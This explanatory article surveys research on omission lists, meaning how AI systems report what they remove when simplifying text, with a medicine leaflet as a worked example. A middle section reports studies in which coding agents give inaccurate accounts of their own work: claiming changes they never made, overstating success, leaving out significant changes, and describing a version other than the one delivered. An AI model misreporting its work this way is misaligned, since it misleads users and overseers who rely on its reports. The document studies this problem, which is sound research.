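No published AbsenceBench scores appear to exist for models released in 2026. In June 2026, the leaderboard on the AbsenceBench website, *Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing*, still had the original 2025 models at the top. The scores above therefore come from older models, and today's models may do much better.

The newest result is for Claude 4 Sonnet, also a 2025 model. In *Croissant Tasks*, Benjelloun, Bianco and colleagues (2026) tested whether a coding agent could rebuild published experiments from a description, using AbsenceBench as one of five examples. The agent wrote two versions of the test, one with the original prompts and one with more general wording, and ran both on 3,278 cases.

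| Kind of text | Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning | Claude 4 Sonnet, original prompts | Claude 4 Sonnet, general prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 72.7 | 98.6 | 98.6 |
| Numbers | 96.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Code changes | 40.0 | 44.7 | 23.4 |

The improvement isn't all due to the newer model. In the first full run, Claude 4 Sonnet often stopped following the instructions on long prompts. Benjelloun and colleagues then processed the cases in batches of 80, checked that each batch was complete and in order, and repeated some that were not. With the original prompts, F1 over all the lines together rose from 71% to 96%. Both runs used the same model, so much of the original difficulty may have come from the procedure, and a user who asks once in a chat window gets none of these checks.

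These results also weaken the strong form of the attention-gap hypothesis. Claude 4 Sonnet, presumably a transformer like its predecessor, found nearly all the missing lines of poetry without any markers. If its design prevented it from detecting gaps, it should not have scored 98.6%, even with batching.

Code changes remained difficult because the model listed too many lines, which isn't the reason the hypothesis suggests. With the original prompts, Claude 4 Sonnet found 99.9% of the deleted lines, but its precision was only 29% because it listed 13 lines per case when fewer than four were missing. It wasn't copying out every changed line, since a case with four missing lines at a 10% deletion rate has about 40 changed lines. With the general prompts, it listed 26 lines per case and precision fell to 13%. Benjelloun and colleagues think the difference arises because the original prompts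 tell the model to ignore the unchanged lines around each edit.

Many lists can also be flawed even when F1 is high. Even in the better version of the rerun, only 63% of the answers were exactly right, so someone who needs to know whether a particular list is complete would still have to check it.

### When to use diff instead

Fu and colleagues point out that a simple program could solve every case in AbsenceBench, in time proportional to the length of the text. Diff is such a program. If an AI system told to correct the spelling of the medicine leaflet also dropped "Store below 25 °C", a diff would report that line as removed, with very little computation, and would do the same for a leaflet of 500 lines. A current model would very likely get the five-line version right too, but for the long one, a reader couldn't tell from the model's answer alone whether the list was complete.

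When an AI system has cut text without rewording it, a model is therefore a worse tool than a diff program for listing the cuts. A user who prefers to work in a chatbot that can run programs is better off asking it to run a diff on the two texts and explain the result. The diff program then produces the list, and the model only has to describe the lines it is given.

The advice doesn't apply to simplified text, where diff produces many false alarms and a model can at least recognize a paraphrase. AbsenceBench contains no paraphrases, and Fu and colleagues regard it only as a minimum requirement. A model that passes might still miss the lost warfarin exception, because a shorter version of its sentence remains in the text.

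## Asking the rewriter to report its own cuts

In AbsenceBench, a program removed the lines and a model had to find them. A language model that makes the cuts itself keeps no record of what it leaves out. It writes the rewrite one token at a time, with no separate step for deleting a detail such as the storage temperature. Unless the system makes the model log each edit, a model asked to list its cuts has to reconstruct them from the two texts, much as another reader would.

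### Four arrangements on the leaflet

The simplest approach is to ask for both in one request, such as "Simplify this leaflet and list what you removed." The model writes the three-sentence rewrite and then the list in the same reply. An invented but plausible list is "Removed trial statistics, storage instructions and other minor details." The first two entries are correct but vague. The third could refer to the tablet strength, the daily limit, the warfarin exception or nothing in particular, and a patient can't tell which. The model has the information it needs, because the source and the finished rewrite are both in its context when it starts the list, but the request doesn't include an instruction to compare them.

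In a separate request, the user can give the source and the rewrite to the same model or another one and ask only for the differences. *Actionable Feedback* (2026) does this with hospital summaries, giving a model an AI draft and the version a clinician edited, and asking for every separate edit. On the leaflet, the model could still mistake the shortened warfarin sentence for a match, or overlook "Adults" and give a false alarm.

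The model can also list its cuts before rewriting ("I will remove the trial figures and the storage temperature"), which gives a person the chance to object before anything is lost. But the list is only a plan, and the rewrite may not match it. If the model drops the warfarin exception while shortening that sentence for style, the list will omit that cut. If it keeps the storage temperature after all, the list will include a cut that was never made.

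Models may not be able to predict their own cuts. *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (2025) had 13 models summarize documents at lengths from 10 to 200 words and tracked which questions the shorter summaries could still answer. Each model was consistent about what it dropped, but when asked directly how important each topic was, the models gave answers that did not reveal the priorities their summaries followed. The models were from 2023 and 2024, and they had no declared list of cuts to follow. A model that lists its cuts first has the list in its context while it rewrites, which should help it comply, though nobody seems to have measured how much.

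In the last arrangement, the model edits the text only by issuing commands such as "delete words 7 to 11 of sentence 3", which an ordinary program carries out. The log of commands is the list of cuts. It includes every deletion, because the program removes words only in response to a command. But its entries are bare operations, so a patient would have to work out what each one means.

### Tests on prose and figures

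No published study appears to have compared a model's list of what it cut when simplifying a text with what it actually cut. In the closest tests, researchers gave a model two versions of a text, neither of which it had written, and asked it for the differences.

In *GEE! Grammar Error Explanation with Large Language Models*, Song, Krishna and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 the original and corrected versions of 30 German sentences by language learners and asked it to explain every correction. It covered 60% of the corrections (its recall), with a precision of 68%. In one short sentence, it reported that the word "Sie" had moved, which it had not. When the researchers added a handmade list of all the edits to the prompt, precision rose to 86% and recall to 82%, so GPT-4 still left out nearly a fifth of the listed edits.

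To fix this, they first ran a rough string comparison, then had a model turn the raw differences into sensible edits. The best version for German found 92% of the edits. GPT-4 is an old model, and a current one would probably do much better on single sentences. But a leaflet that an AI has reworded throughout is harder to compare than a sentence with a few corrections.

In a newer test, *EdiTikZ* (Greisinger, Zhao and Eger, 2026) asked Qwen3.6-27B to describe the changes between two versions of a scientific figure, given both images and the code that draws them. Annotators found at least one error in half of the descriptions; 34% had omissions and 10% had inventions. Without the code, the share with an error rose to 80%, which suggests that an exact textual record helps a great deal. The annotators still rated 83% of the descriptions made with the code as good or very good, so a list can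 evidently look good overall while missing an item.

### Coding agents' accounts of their own changes

Coding agents, which are language models that edit files and run commands, usually finish a job with a written report. The software also keeps an exact record of the work, so comparing the two gives direct evidence of how accurately the agents describe what they did.

Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026) examined 23,247 pull requests, which are proposed code changes with a description attached, in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*. A rough automatic score flagged 1.7% of the descriptions as clearly inconsistent with the code, but it caught only 55% of the inconsistent ones in a hand-labelled sample. The researchers also sorted 432 descriptions that matched the code only partly or not at all. In 45% of these, the main problem was that the description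 claimed a change the agent had not made. Another 22% left out significant changes, and 19% were boilerplate. An omission list can fail in the same ways, by reporting a cut that the rewriter didn't make, leaving out a real one, or using a vague phrase like "minor details removed".

*How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) is also fairly reassuring, since it found that agents' descriptions were generally close in meaning to their changes. But similarity is a weak test of completeness, because a description of the leaflet's changes that omitted only the warfarin exception would still score well.

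Closer reading gives a much worse figure. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, checked 435 reports against the agents' logs and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of them. That rate doesn't apply directly to omission lists, because most such claims (69% in a separate set of 339) overstated success, for example by announcing a repair that didn't work. The nearest equivalent on an omission list would be an assurance that nothing important is missing.

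A model's report can also describe a different version from the one it delivers. In *AgentSWE* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its final program produced the required output, but the file it delivered differed from every version it had run. Similarly, an omission list could fail to match the final rewrite if the model edits the text after writing the list.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, studied 5,851 coding sessions and found that the final report referred to only about one action in eleven. The share was bound to be low, because an average report contained about four claims, an average session contained about 65 actions, and the researchers matched each claim to at most one action. The more important finding for lists of cuts is that the further an agent's actions departed from its stated plan, the more its report tended to resemble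 the plan. A model that declares its cuts and then departs from them while rewriting might therefore just repeat the declaration when it reports on its work.

### DELEGATE-52 and damage without a report

Many editing jobs end with an edited file and no account of the changes. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, April 2026) measures what can happen to a document in such jobs. Its benchmark, DELEGATE-52, has real documents from 52 professional domains, including accounting, music notation and recipes.

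Every task in it is reversible. For the leaflet, the first instruction might be to split the text into a dosage file and a warnings file, and the second to merge them back in the original order. A perfect model would return the original leaflet, so the researchers can measure the damage without writing a reference answer. They tested 19 models on ten of these round trips in a row, or 20 edits.

After each round trip, a program written for that domain split the document into its parts and compared them with the original. In a recipe, the ingredients and the steps each count for 40% of the score and the tips for 20%. Changing 200 g of butter to 800 g lowers the score sharply, while changing it to 0.2 kg has no effect. After 20 edits, the three best models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT 5.4) had lost 25% on average, and the average loss across all 19 models was about 50%. The score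 weights the parts of a document, so a 25% loss does not mean a quarter of the words were gone.

Laban and colleagues call this damage silent. No human users took part, so the study doesn't show that people would have missed it, but the results suggest several reasons why they might:

- The errors were rare and large. Drops of at least ten points in a single round trip caused about 80% of the total loss, while other rounds were almost perfect. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, only 6.5% of runs had such a drop after two edits, but 38% had one after 20. A user who checked the first edit would usually have found nothing wrong.
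- Each edit ran in a new session, so the model received an already damaged file with nothing to mark it as damaged.
- Weaker models mostly deleted content, but the best models mostly altered it, which leaves a document that looks complete.
- A general check by another model was too coarse. GPT 5.4, working as an LLM judge, captured at most a quarter of the variation in the detailed scores.

The third point limits what an omission list could catch here. If an edit changed the leaflet's "Store below 25 °C" to "Store below 35 °C", the leaflet would still give a storage temperature, so a list of missing content would not include the change.

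Newer models have come out since, and scores on this benchmark rose quickly. GPT 4o scored 15% after 20 edits, and GPT 5.4, released 16 months later, scored 72%. The method also can't measure simplification, because no instruction can restore a detail that the rewrite was supposed to drop.

### Detecting a flaw and stating it

The models in DELEGATE-52 were not asked what they had damaged, so some of them might have been able to answer. The idea that a model can detect more than it reports dates back at least to *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and Wu, 2022). They trained models to critique summaries, including the models' own, and the critiques helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed. They also compared how well a model could write critiques with how well it could recognize a flawed answer. The results suggested that even large models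 had relevant knowledge that they left out of their critiques.

*What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in coding agents. The researchers stopped agents at several points during 37 tasks and asked them 4,799 questions about their own work, such as which scripts they had created and what each did. The agents answered 93.6% correctly. A second model answered 52.0% correctly when it had read only the agents' reports to the user, and 92.7% when it had the full record of the work. The agents therefore had access to most of the missing information when they wrote the reports.

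Much of what these agents left out of their reports may not have mattered, but the gap was still 36 points on questions that two other models both judged relevant to a supervisor. The need to keep reports short doesn't fully explain the gap, because scores rose by about eight points when a model rewrote the reports at the same total length with the full record in view.

The study also shows that vague entries help little. Two annotators examined a sample of the information that readers could not recover from the reports. They estimated that the report had mentioned it without enough detail in 55% to 59% of cases and had not mentioned it at all in 34% to 42%. For example, one report mentioned a test with a fake database program but not the two scripts involved or what each was for. Adding another brief mention to such reports made no measurable difference. Adding the supporting detail raised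 scores by 19 points more, but the researchers knew the correct answers when they chose that detail, so some gain was certain.

A patient who reads the entry "Trial statistics removed" learns that the source had numbers, but not that 31 of 412 people felt sick. A useful entry has to contain the lost content, or enough of it for the reader to decide whether to look it up.

The wording of the request also matters. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra the reports and logs from their study and asked whether it could find any unfaithful claims. Its average F1 was about 80%. The same model scored 93% with a procedure that went through the claims and checked for known kinds of misreporting. For the leaflet, "Does the rewrite still give a daily limit?" is likely to get a better answer than "What did you leave out?", but someone has to think of the daily limit first.

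### Edit operations as a record

A model that edits by writing commands doesn't have to recall its cuts afterward. *Causal Edit Serialization* (Robinson, 2026) describes a language model trained to work this way. After the source text, the model writes a series of operations, each of which deletes, inserts, replaces, copies or moves a passage. It names the operation, points to positions in the source, then adds any new words. A separate program applies the operations. The positions always refer to the original text, so an early deletion doesn't shift the positions used by later operations.

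Pointing to positions also avoids an ambiguity in search-and-replace commands, which identify a passage by quoting it. "Do not take" occurs twice in the leaflet, so a command to delete those words could refer to either occurrence.

These operations would turn the leaflet into its rewrite. The last column is not part of the record; a person has added it.

| Sentence | Operation | Effect on the meaning |
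|---|---|---|
| 1 | Replace word 2 with "can" | None |
| 1 | Delete words 5 and 6 | The tablet strength is gone |
| 2 | Delete the sentence | The daily limit is gone |
| 3 | Delete words 7 to 11 | The warfarin ban loses its exception |
| 4 | Replace the sentence with "Some people feel sick at first" | Nausea remains, but its frequency is gone |
| 5 | Delete the sentence | The storage temperature is gone |

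This is much cleaner than the diff of the whole leaflet, which ran the exception and most of the nausea sentence together. But it depends on the model choosing sensible boundaries for its edits. The model could also have replaced all five sentences with the three new ones in a single operation, and that record would be just as exact but useless as a list of cuts.

The record also doesn't separate harmless edits from harmful ones. The first and fourth sentences both have a "replace", but only one of them loses anything. A person or a model still has to write the last column. A program can then check that every operation has an explanation and request any that are missing, which isn't possible when the model writes the list from memory.

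The log of cuts has to come from the program that applies the edits. *How Should Diffusion Language Models Edit Code?* (2026) includes a test on 64 pieces of Wikipedia text, in which a model's replace commands took effect in 10.9% of cases. A list of those commands would have been mostly changes that never happened.

Robinson's results are early, and his largest model has about 1.4 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Given passages that a program had deliberately damaged, it produced a valid series of operations 90.5% of the time but restored the exact original only 5.3% of the time. The low restoration rate reflects poor editing, not an inaccurate log, since even a wrong edit is logged correctly. He also tested grammar correction but not simplification, which changes most sentences and would produce long replacements like the one for sentence 4.

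Larger models might not edit in small steps even when they can. Laban and colleagues gave four GPT models tools for running code and writing files, which should have let them make precise changes. The models tended to write out whole files instead, and scored an average of six points lower than without the tools.

### When the list reveals what the cut should hide

Some cuts are meant to keep information from the reader. Suppose the manufacturer hasn't published its trial and asks an AI system to remove the figures from the leaflet before it goes to pharmacies. The list entry most useful to a patient, "In a trial, 31 of 412 patients reported nausea", would then reveal the figures the manufacturer wanted to withhold.

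Models already report their cuts without being asked for a list. *Nothing to See Here* (Zhang, Jiang and Zhang, 2026) describes a user who asked an assistant to remove a password from some code before sharing it. The assistant removed the password, then repeated it in a comment explaining the change. The paper calls such statements *revision traces* and sorts them by how much they disclose. On the leaflet, "Removed the figure of 31 in 412" would identify the item, "Removed a side-effect rate" would describe it, and "Removed one item" would reveal only that something had changed.

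In a controlled test with 100 tasks and six models, about half of the replies contained a revision trace after a user withdrew an item. Readers could recover the item from about 13% of all replies, mainly because of these traces. Among 1,239 replies with a trace, readers recovered the item from 303. After the sentence with the trace was deleted, they recovered it from only 24, compared with 293 when an unrelated sentence of similar length was deleted instead.

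Telling the model that the whole reply would go to the recipient didn't solve the problem, as 36% of replies still had a trace. In ordinary chats, 57% of full replies contained one, but only 5% of the documents inside those replies did, because models mostly put such remarks before or after the document. Software that produces an omission list should therefore keep it in a separate file and send it only to people who may see the source. Other recipients can get a list that marks confidential cuts as "one item withheld", though that entry would be far too vague for a patient who needs to know about warfarin.

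## InfoLossQA: reporting cuts as questions and answers

A patient can't learn much from an entry as bare as "Trial statistics removed". Trienes and colleagues designed a fuller kind of entry for InfoLossQA, their study of what medical abstracts lose in simplification. It has up to four parts:

- a question that a lay reader could ask after reading only the rewrite
- an answer in plain language
- the passage in the source that supports the answer
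- the vague passage in the rewrite that the answer makes precise, if there is one

The last part is empty when the rewrite omits the content entirely. Lay readers may not think to ask how long a treatment lasted or who took part in the trial, so an InfoLossQA entry includes the question as well as the answer.

### Questions that presuppose nothing new

A question has to make sense to someone who hasn't seen the source or the answer. Trienes and colleagues call this *givenness*, a term from linguistics. A question may use only ideas that the rewrite mentions, that a reader could infer from it, or that people generally know.

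InfoLossQA gives the example of a trial of arm-cranking, which is like pedalling with the hands, combined with electrical muscle stimulation (EMS) of the legs. According to the source, "acute/chronic" exercise of this kind improves the function of the main artery in the arm more than the same exercise without EMS, while according to the rewrite, it can improve "arm function" more. The rewrite omits "acute/chronic", so a reader can't tell that the result covers both single and repeated sessions. "Arm function" is also much broader than the function of an artery, and could lead a reader to expect stronger arms.

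For the deletion, a good question is "On what timeframes does EMS improve training?" A bad one is "Did EMS improve training in acute and chronic applications?", because nothing in the rewrite suggests that the researchers looked at both, and a reader could guess that the answer is yes. For the oversimplification, the question is how the researchers measured EMS's effectiveness. The answer is that they measured how far the main artery of the arm widens, which corrects the impression that the trial was about strength.

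A question about a deletion can draw on the whole rewrite, but one about an oversimplification can draw only on the text up to the end of the vague passage, because Trienes and colleagues imagined software in which people open the entries as they read.

### Two entries for the leaflet

In this format, the lost storage temperature and the lost nausea figures become the following entries.

| Part | Storage | Nausea |
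|---|---|---|
| Question | How should I store the tablets? | How many people feel sick, and when? |
| Answer | Keep them below 25 °C. | In a trial, 31 of 412 patients felt sick, usually in the first two days. |
| Passage in the source | "Store below 25 °C." | "In a trial of 412 patients, 31 reported nausea, usually in the first two days." |
| Vague passage in the rewrite | None | "Some people feel sick at first." |

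The rewrite has nothing on storage, but the question still passes the test, since most people know that medicines can need special storage.

The warfarin exception is harder to put into a question. "When can I take this with warfarin?" presupposes that there are exceptions, but the rewrite states an absolute ban. "Does my doctor have to agree first?" reveals the answer. "Are there any exceptions to the warfarin rule?" presupposes nothing, but the annotation guidelines advise against yes-or-no questions. That question is probably still the best choice, because a patient has no reason to look for an exception to a rule that seems absolute.

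The exception is also hard to classify. Under the guidelines' rule of thumb, missing information is likely an oversimplification if it could attach to something in the rewrite. The exception could attach to the warfarin sentence and "200 mg" to "one tablet", so both would be oversimplifications, although the hand-written list has them as deletions.

### What the annotators recorded

The dataset has 104 abstracts of randomized medical trials, which GPT-4 simplified for "an average adult". Three annotators with training in linguistics and experience with medical texts wrote 1,000 question-answer pairs. Two of them worked independently on each abstract, and a typical abstract took one person 22 minutes. The rewrites were on average only 13% shorter than the sources, so a reader couldn't have judged from their length how much detail was lost.

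Oversimplifications made up 74.1% of the losses and deletions 25.9%. The broad rule of thumb probably raises the share of oversimplifications, and a stricter definition would count some of them as deletions. The share of oversimplifications ranged from 69% to 90% between annotators, though they didn't all read the same abstracts.

The Methods sections accounted for 41.7% of the losses and the Conclusions for 3.5%. About a third of the questions were about how the researchers had done something, and a quarter were about what a vague term referred to. Questions about causes and consequences were more common for deletions (about 26%) than for oversimplifications (about 5%). GPT-4 therefore tended to blur the details of procedures and was more likely to delete reasons and results entirely.

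These losses range from details that would matter little to most patients, such as the name of the statistical test, to ones that could matter a great deal, such as the dose of a drug. In a sample of 120 pairs the researchers sorted by hand, rewrites rarely lost everything about a central topic such as the treatment. The missing information was usually a more specific detail about a topic the rewrite did mention.

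The annotators recorded only cuts that might matter to an imagined patient, because a full record would have overwhelmed readers. Their guidelines were to include doubtful cases, since a reader can skip a question, but to record a statistic only if it was needed to understand the trial. The lists were still long, with one annotator's questions and answers for an abstract averaging about 200 tokens, nearly three quarters of the length of the rewrite.

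### How far the annotators agreed

Trienes and colleagues compared the source passages that the two annotators of each abstract had marked as lost.

| Unit | What counts as agreement | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Exact passage | Same start, same end and same type of loss | F1 of 0.17 |
| Overlapping passage | The shared words are more than half of all the words that the two people marked | F1 of 0.34 |
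| Sentence | Both people marked something in the sentence, or neither did | Krippendorff's alpha of 0.50 |

Krippendorff's alpha is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

Suppose one annotator of the leaflet marks "31 reported nausea" and another marks "31 reported nausea, usually in the first two days". They noticed the same loss, and they agree by the sentence measure, but they disagree by both passage measures because they share only three words out of nine. Differences in where annotators start and stop marking therefore partly explain the low F1 scores. But an alpha of 0.50 is only moderate agreement, and some annotators who marked the same passage asked different questions about it.

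These figures limit what "a correct list" can mean. If one annotator's passages are scored against the other's as the reference, a trained person who spent 22 minutes on the task gets an F1 of only 0.34, even with the more lenient matching. An AI system with the same score would be no worse than that person, and one that scored 0.9 would mainly have shown that it chooses passages as the reference annotator does. It makes more sense to check whether each entry on a list is true, and to claim that the list is complete only for a stated reader and purpose.

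People can also disagree about whether an entry is true. Later in the study, experts judged whether the rewrite already answered a given question. Their agreement (kappa = 0.50) was the lowest for any of the ten criteria they used.

Similar disagreements appear with other texts and annotators. Vendeville, Ermakova and De Loor (2025), in *Resource for Error Analysis in Text Simplification*, give a formal definition of a harmful loss. If F_src is the set of facts in the source, F_gen the set in the rewrite and F_imp the set that is important for the purpose, then

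loss = (F_src ∩ F_imp) \ F_gen

This is every important source fact that the rewrite lacks. The removal of any other fact counts as legitimate summarization.

The formula is exact, but someone has to decide what belongs in F_imp. Ten annotators applied this label, loss of important content, and other error labels to AI simplifications of scientific sentences. It was the most common error, with 19.6% of 2,659 annotations. On a separate set of 104 sentences, each labelled by five people, kappa for agreement on errors of information and simplification was at most 0.26.

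Specialists disagree as well. *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* had experts rate how important it was for a summary to answer various questions. The average correlation between raters was 0.46 for three physicians rating questions for trial abstracts and 0.16 for five astrophysicists rating questions for papers in their field. Lack of medical training is therefore unlikely to be the only reason the InfoLossQA annotators disagreed.

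Some of the disagreement arises simply because annotators choose different mentions of the same thing. In *Not Worth Mentioning?* (2026), annotators marked the salient statements in a text, and agreement was again only moderate, but it rose substantially when the researchers treated such mentions as interchangeable. A fair comparison of two omission lists should also treat them as interchangeable, since a source can state a fact several times.

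A fixed set of topics may help more. For *MAPLE* (2026), annotators searched articles on medical trials for 16 set aspects, such as funding and blinding (keeping participants unaware of which treatment they receive). Their kappa for choosing sentences was 0.80, and their F1 for choosing phrases was 0.64. These figures aren't directly comparable with InfoLossQA's, because the annotators looked for evidence in one text rather than losses between two, and the score counted finding nothing as perfect agreement if both annotators did so. Still, two people who checked the leaflet for the dose, the daily limit, interactions, side effects and storage would probably produce similar lists. But a checklist misses any loss that its author didn't anticipate.

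### Two automatic methods

Trienes and colleagues tried two ways to produce the entries automatically. *End-to-end prompting* gives a language model both texts, detailed instructions and one worked example. In one reply, the model must find each loss, explain why it is a loss, and write the question and answer. The researchers tested GPT-4 and two open models, Llama2-70B and Mistral-7B.

The other method is a pipeline that separates finding the losses from writing about them. GPT-4 splits each source sentence into atomic facts, and a smaller model checks whether the rewrite *entails* each one (whether the fact follows from the rewrite). The smaller model labels a fact "neutral" if the rewrite neither entails nor contradicts it. GPT-4 then writes a question and answer for every neutral fact.

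This rule could miss the warfarin exception. According to the leaflet, a patient may take the medicine with warfarin if a doctor has agreed. The rewrite has "Do not take it with warfarin", so the smaller model might label this fact as contradicted instead of neutral, and the pipeline would write no entry for it. A safer version would also report contradicted facts.

Two experts independently assessed about 100 entries from each system and compared the systems' lists with the human ones for half of the abstracts. Trienes and colleagues don't report precision under that name, so the table's "Real losses" figures give the nearest measure, the share of questions that the rewrite answered only vaguely or not at all.

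| System | Entries per abstract | Real losses | Human entries recalled fully | Recalled at least partly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 4.9 | 62.8% | 14.2% | 18.3% |
| Llama2-70B | 6.7 | 53.9% | 16.2% | 20.6% |
| GPT-4 | 4.6 | 91.5% | 28.1% | 31.5% |
| Pipeline | 16.5 | 74.5% | 22.9% | 42.9% |

Nearly all of GPT-4's entries were about real losses, but its lists lacked most of the losses people had recorded. If a list didn't mention side effects, a patient couldn't conclude that the rewrite had kept everything about them. The pipeline found more of the losses people had recorded, at least in part, but about a quarter of its questions were false alarms, and its lists were more than three times as long as GPT-4's. Its entries also covered smaller pieces of information, so several might correspond to one human entry.

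The recall figures understate how well the systems did. The human reference combined two annotators' lists and averaged 9.6 entries per abstract. GPT-4 averaged 4.6, so even if each of its entries had matched a different human entry, recall would have been below 50%. The evaluation also didn't score a second person's list for recall, and the low agreement between annotators suggests that score would have been far from perfect. Finally, a program ruled out pairs of entries with dissimilar wording before the experts saw them, which may have hidden a few matches.

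When GPT-4 found a loss, its answers were fully correct in 94% of ratings and contained invented content in 1%. They were less suitable for lay readers, since half contained unexplained jargon, compared with 28% of the pipeline's. The pipeline did worse on givenness, with only 58% of its questions avoiding ideas that were new to the reader, compared with 82% of GPT-4's.

The assessment took the experts 84 hours, so Trienes and colleagues also tested whether an LLM judge could replace them. GPT-4o matched human entries with system entries about as consistently as the experts did (a kappa of 0.67, against 0.70 between experts). It was much less reliable at judging whether the rewrite already answered a question (a kappa of 0.33, against 0.50 between experts). That judgment determines whether an entry is a false alarm.

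### Newer models and other kinds of text

These results are now mainly of historical interest, because the systems that wrote the entries date from 2023. Nobody appears to have published a rerun with current models, which would very likely write clearer answers and raise fewer false alarms. It is harder to predict whether they would also choose the losses that people care about.

*Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* provides the closest evidence, covering models up to GPT-4o. When GPT-4o rated the importance of questions directly, its ratings had an average correlation of 0.53 with experts' ratings. The priorities reflected in its summaries had a correlation of only 0.25 with the experts' ratings. A model asked what matters may therefore choose better entries for an omission list than its summaries suggest.

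Newer work also tries to define the reader in advance. *Information Satisfaction* (2026) gives a model a description of a reader's role and information needs, and has it list what a good summary of the source should contain for that reader. The model then checks whether the summary covers each item. The uncovered items form an omission list for that kind of reader, but what the list catches depends on how specific the items are. For a patient on warfarin, the item "whether the medicine is safe with warfarin" would probably count as covered, because the rewrite addresses the subject. The more specific item "a doctor can approve use with warfarin" would reveal the cut.

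*PlainMedScale* (2026), a paper on a collection of German and English medical texts, concludes that a general threshold for completeness is difficult to define because whether an omission is acceptable depends on the text's purpose. A reference work for professionals, a guide to treatment decisions and a plain-language page on what to do next need different content.

*Profiling German Text Simplification with Interpretable Model-Fingerprints* (2026) also uses entailment to measure coverage, but in the opposite direction from InfoLossQA. It tests whether the source implies the simplification. If the source says that 31 of 412 patients reported nausea and the simplification says that some people feel sick, the source does imply the simplification, so this test could treat the lost figures as covered. The InfoLossQA pipeline would list them, because "some people" doesn't imply 31 in 412. The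 German measure also considers similarity of meaning, which might lower the score but wouldn't identify the missing number.

Another approach restores the lost content instead of listing it. *Automated Feedback Loops to Protect Text Simplification with Generative AI* (2025) looks for medical names and repeated words that have gone missing from a simplified text and puts them back. This made the texts more similar to their originals than adding words at random did. But "warfarin" occurs in both versions of the leaflet, so a search for missing names would not find the lost exception.

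InfoLossQA also left open whether its entries help readers, since no patients took part. *LLM-based Lossless Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension* (Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues, 2025) shows how a test could work, although it studied simplified texts without omission lists. The study used a model that revises its own output to lose as little information as possible, and tested 4,563 people on 31 texts from six subject areas. Participants answered multiple-choice questions after seeing the original, the simplified version or both, and simplification improved accuracy most clearly for biomedical articles. A similar trial could give some people the leaflet's rewrite alone and others the rewrite with its entries, then ask both groups how many tablets they may take in a day and whether a doctor can approve use with warfarin.

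## MED-OMIT: splitting the source into facts and checking each one

The InfoLossQA pipeline went through the source fact by fact. This procedure, *claim-level alignment*, has three steps:

1. Extract the atomic claims from the source.
2. Look for the part of the rewrite that conveys each claim.
3. List every claim for which there is no such part.

The second step replaces a general search for omissions with a series of specific questions. Fox and colleagues found that these questions catch omissions that models miss when they judge a whole clinical note at once, as long as the list of facts is good.

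### The leaflet, claim by claim

The leaflet's five sentences yield nine claims.

| Claim from the source | Closest words in the rewrite | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The medicine is for adults. | "Adults" | Covered |
| A dose is one tablet. | "one tablet" | Covered |
| The interval between doses is six hours. | "every six hours" | Covered |
| Each tablet contains 200 mg. | None | Listed |
| The limit is four tablets in 24 hours. | "one tablet every six hours" | Doubtful |
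| Do not take it with warfarin without a doctor's agreement. | "Do not take it with warfarin" | Covered |
| A doctor can agree to use with warfarin. | None | Listed |
| In a trial, 31 of 412 patients reported nausea, usually in the first two days. | "Some people feel sick at first" | Listed as an oversimplification |
| Store below 25 °C. | None | Listed |

The two warfarin claims come from one sentence. The rewrite's absolute ban implies the source's conditional one, because someone who never combines the two medicines also never combines them without a doctor's agreement. A program that checked the sentence as a single claim could reasonably mark it as covered and leave the exception off the list.

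The rewrite covers the daily limit only if the test accepts a limit that the reader has to work out from the six-hour interval. Even then, a program that also splits the rewrite into claims may still list the limit as missing, because "one tablet" and "every six hours" may become separate items, and neither implies the limit alone. A model that reads the whole sentence could combine them and mark the limit as covered. For a medicine, it is safer to list doubtful claims, because a missed limit could lead to an overdose and a false alarm adds only one line to the list.

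### How MED-OMIT works

*MED-OMIT* (Schumacher, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2023) applied this procedure to conversations between patients and doctors and added a score for importance. A peer-reviewed version followed in 2025. The rewrite in this study is the *subjective*, the part of a clinical note that covers the patient's complaint, history, medications and allergies. Doctors often use it to draw up a *differential diagnosis*, a list of conditions that could explain the symptoms.

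The conversations came from ACI-BENCH, a public collection. GPT-4 first cut each one off before the doctor discussed examinations and diagnoses, because a subjective normally precedes those. A language model then wrote the summary, and GPT-4 analysed it with a chain of prompts:

- It extracted a numbered list of facts from the conversation.
- It received the summary and the list, and reported which facts were missing, with a short explanation for each.
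- It wrote a differential diagnosis of up to ten conditions, each marked as probable, possible or unlikely.
- It rated how much each fact mattered to that diagnosis.

GPT-4 received the complete list of facts and checked them all in a single request, rather than answering a separate question about each one.

Under MED-OMIT's strict rule, a fact counts as omitted if the patient reported "severe pain" and the summary says only "pain". The leaflet's nausea figures would therefore be listed, whereas a system that reports only wholly absent content would miss them. The rule also produces entries that few readers would want. For example, one summary noted that a patient with heart failure was keeping to a low-sodium diet, but MED-OMIT still listed as omitted the tater tots and soft pretzels she had been resisting.

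### How it scores importance

GPT-4 sorts the facts into three groups by how much the diagnosis depends on them. A critical fact scores 1, an important one 0.5 and any other 0.1.

These ratings could undervalue a fact that points to an unlikely illness, so MED-OMIT adds a second score for uniqueness. GPT-4 collects the facts for and against each condition on the list, then groups facts that reflect the same process in the body. A fact in a group of |S| facts scores 1/|S|. Pain and swelling at the same joint each score 1/2 because both suggest inflammation, and a doctor who reads only one of them can still suspect it. If eating iceberg lettuce is the only evidence for a Listeria infection, it scores 1, however unlikely the infection is.

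A fact f may belong to several groups S₁ to Sₖ. Its weight is the highest of its scores,

w(f) = max(importance of f, 1/|S₁|, …, 1/|Sₖ|)

and the summary's total is the sum of the weights of all the omitted facts.

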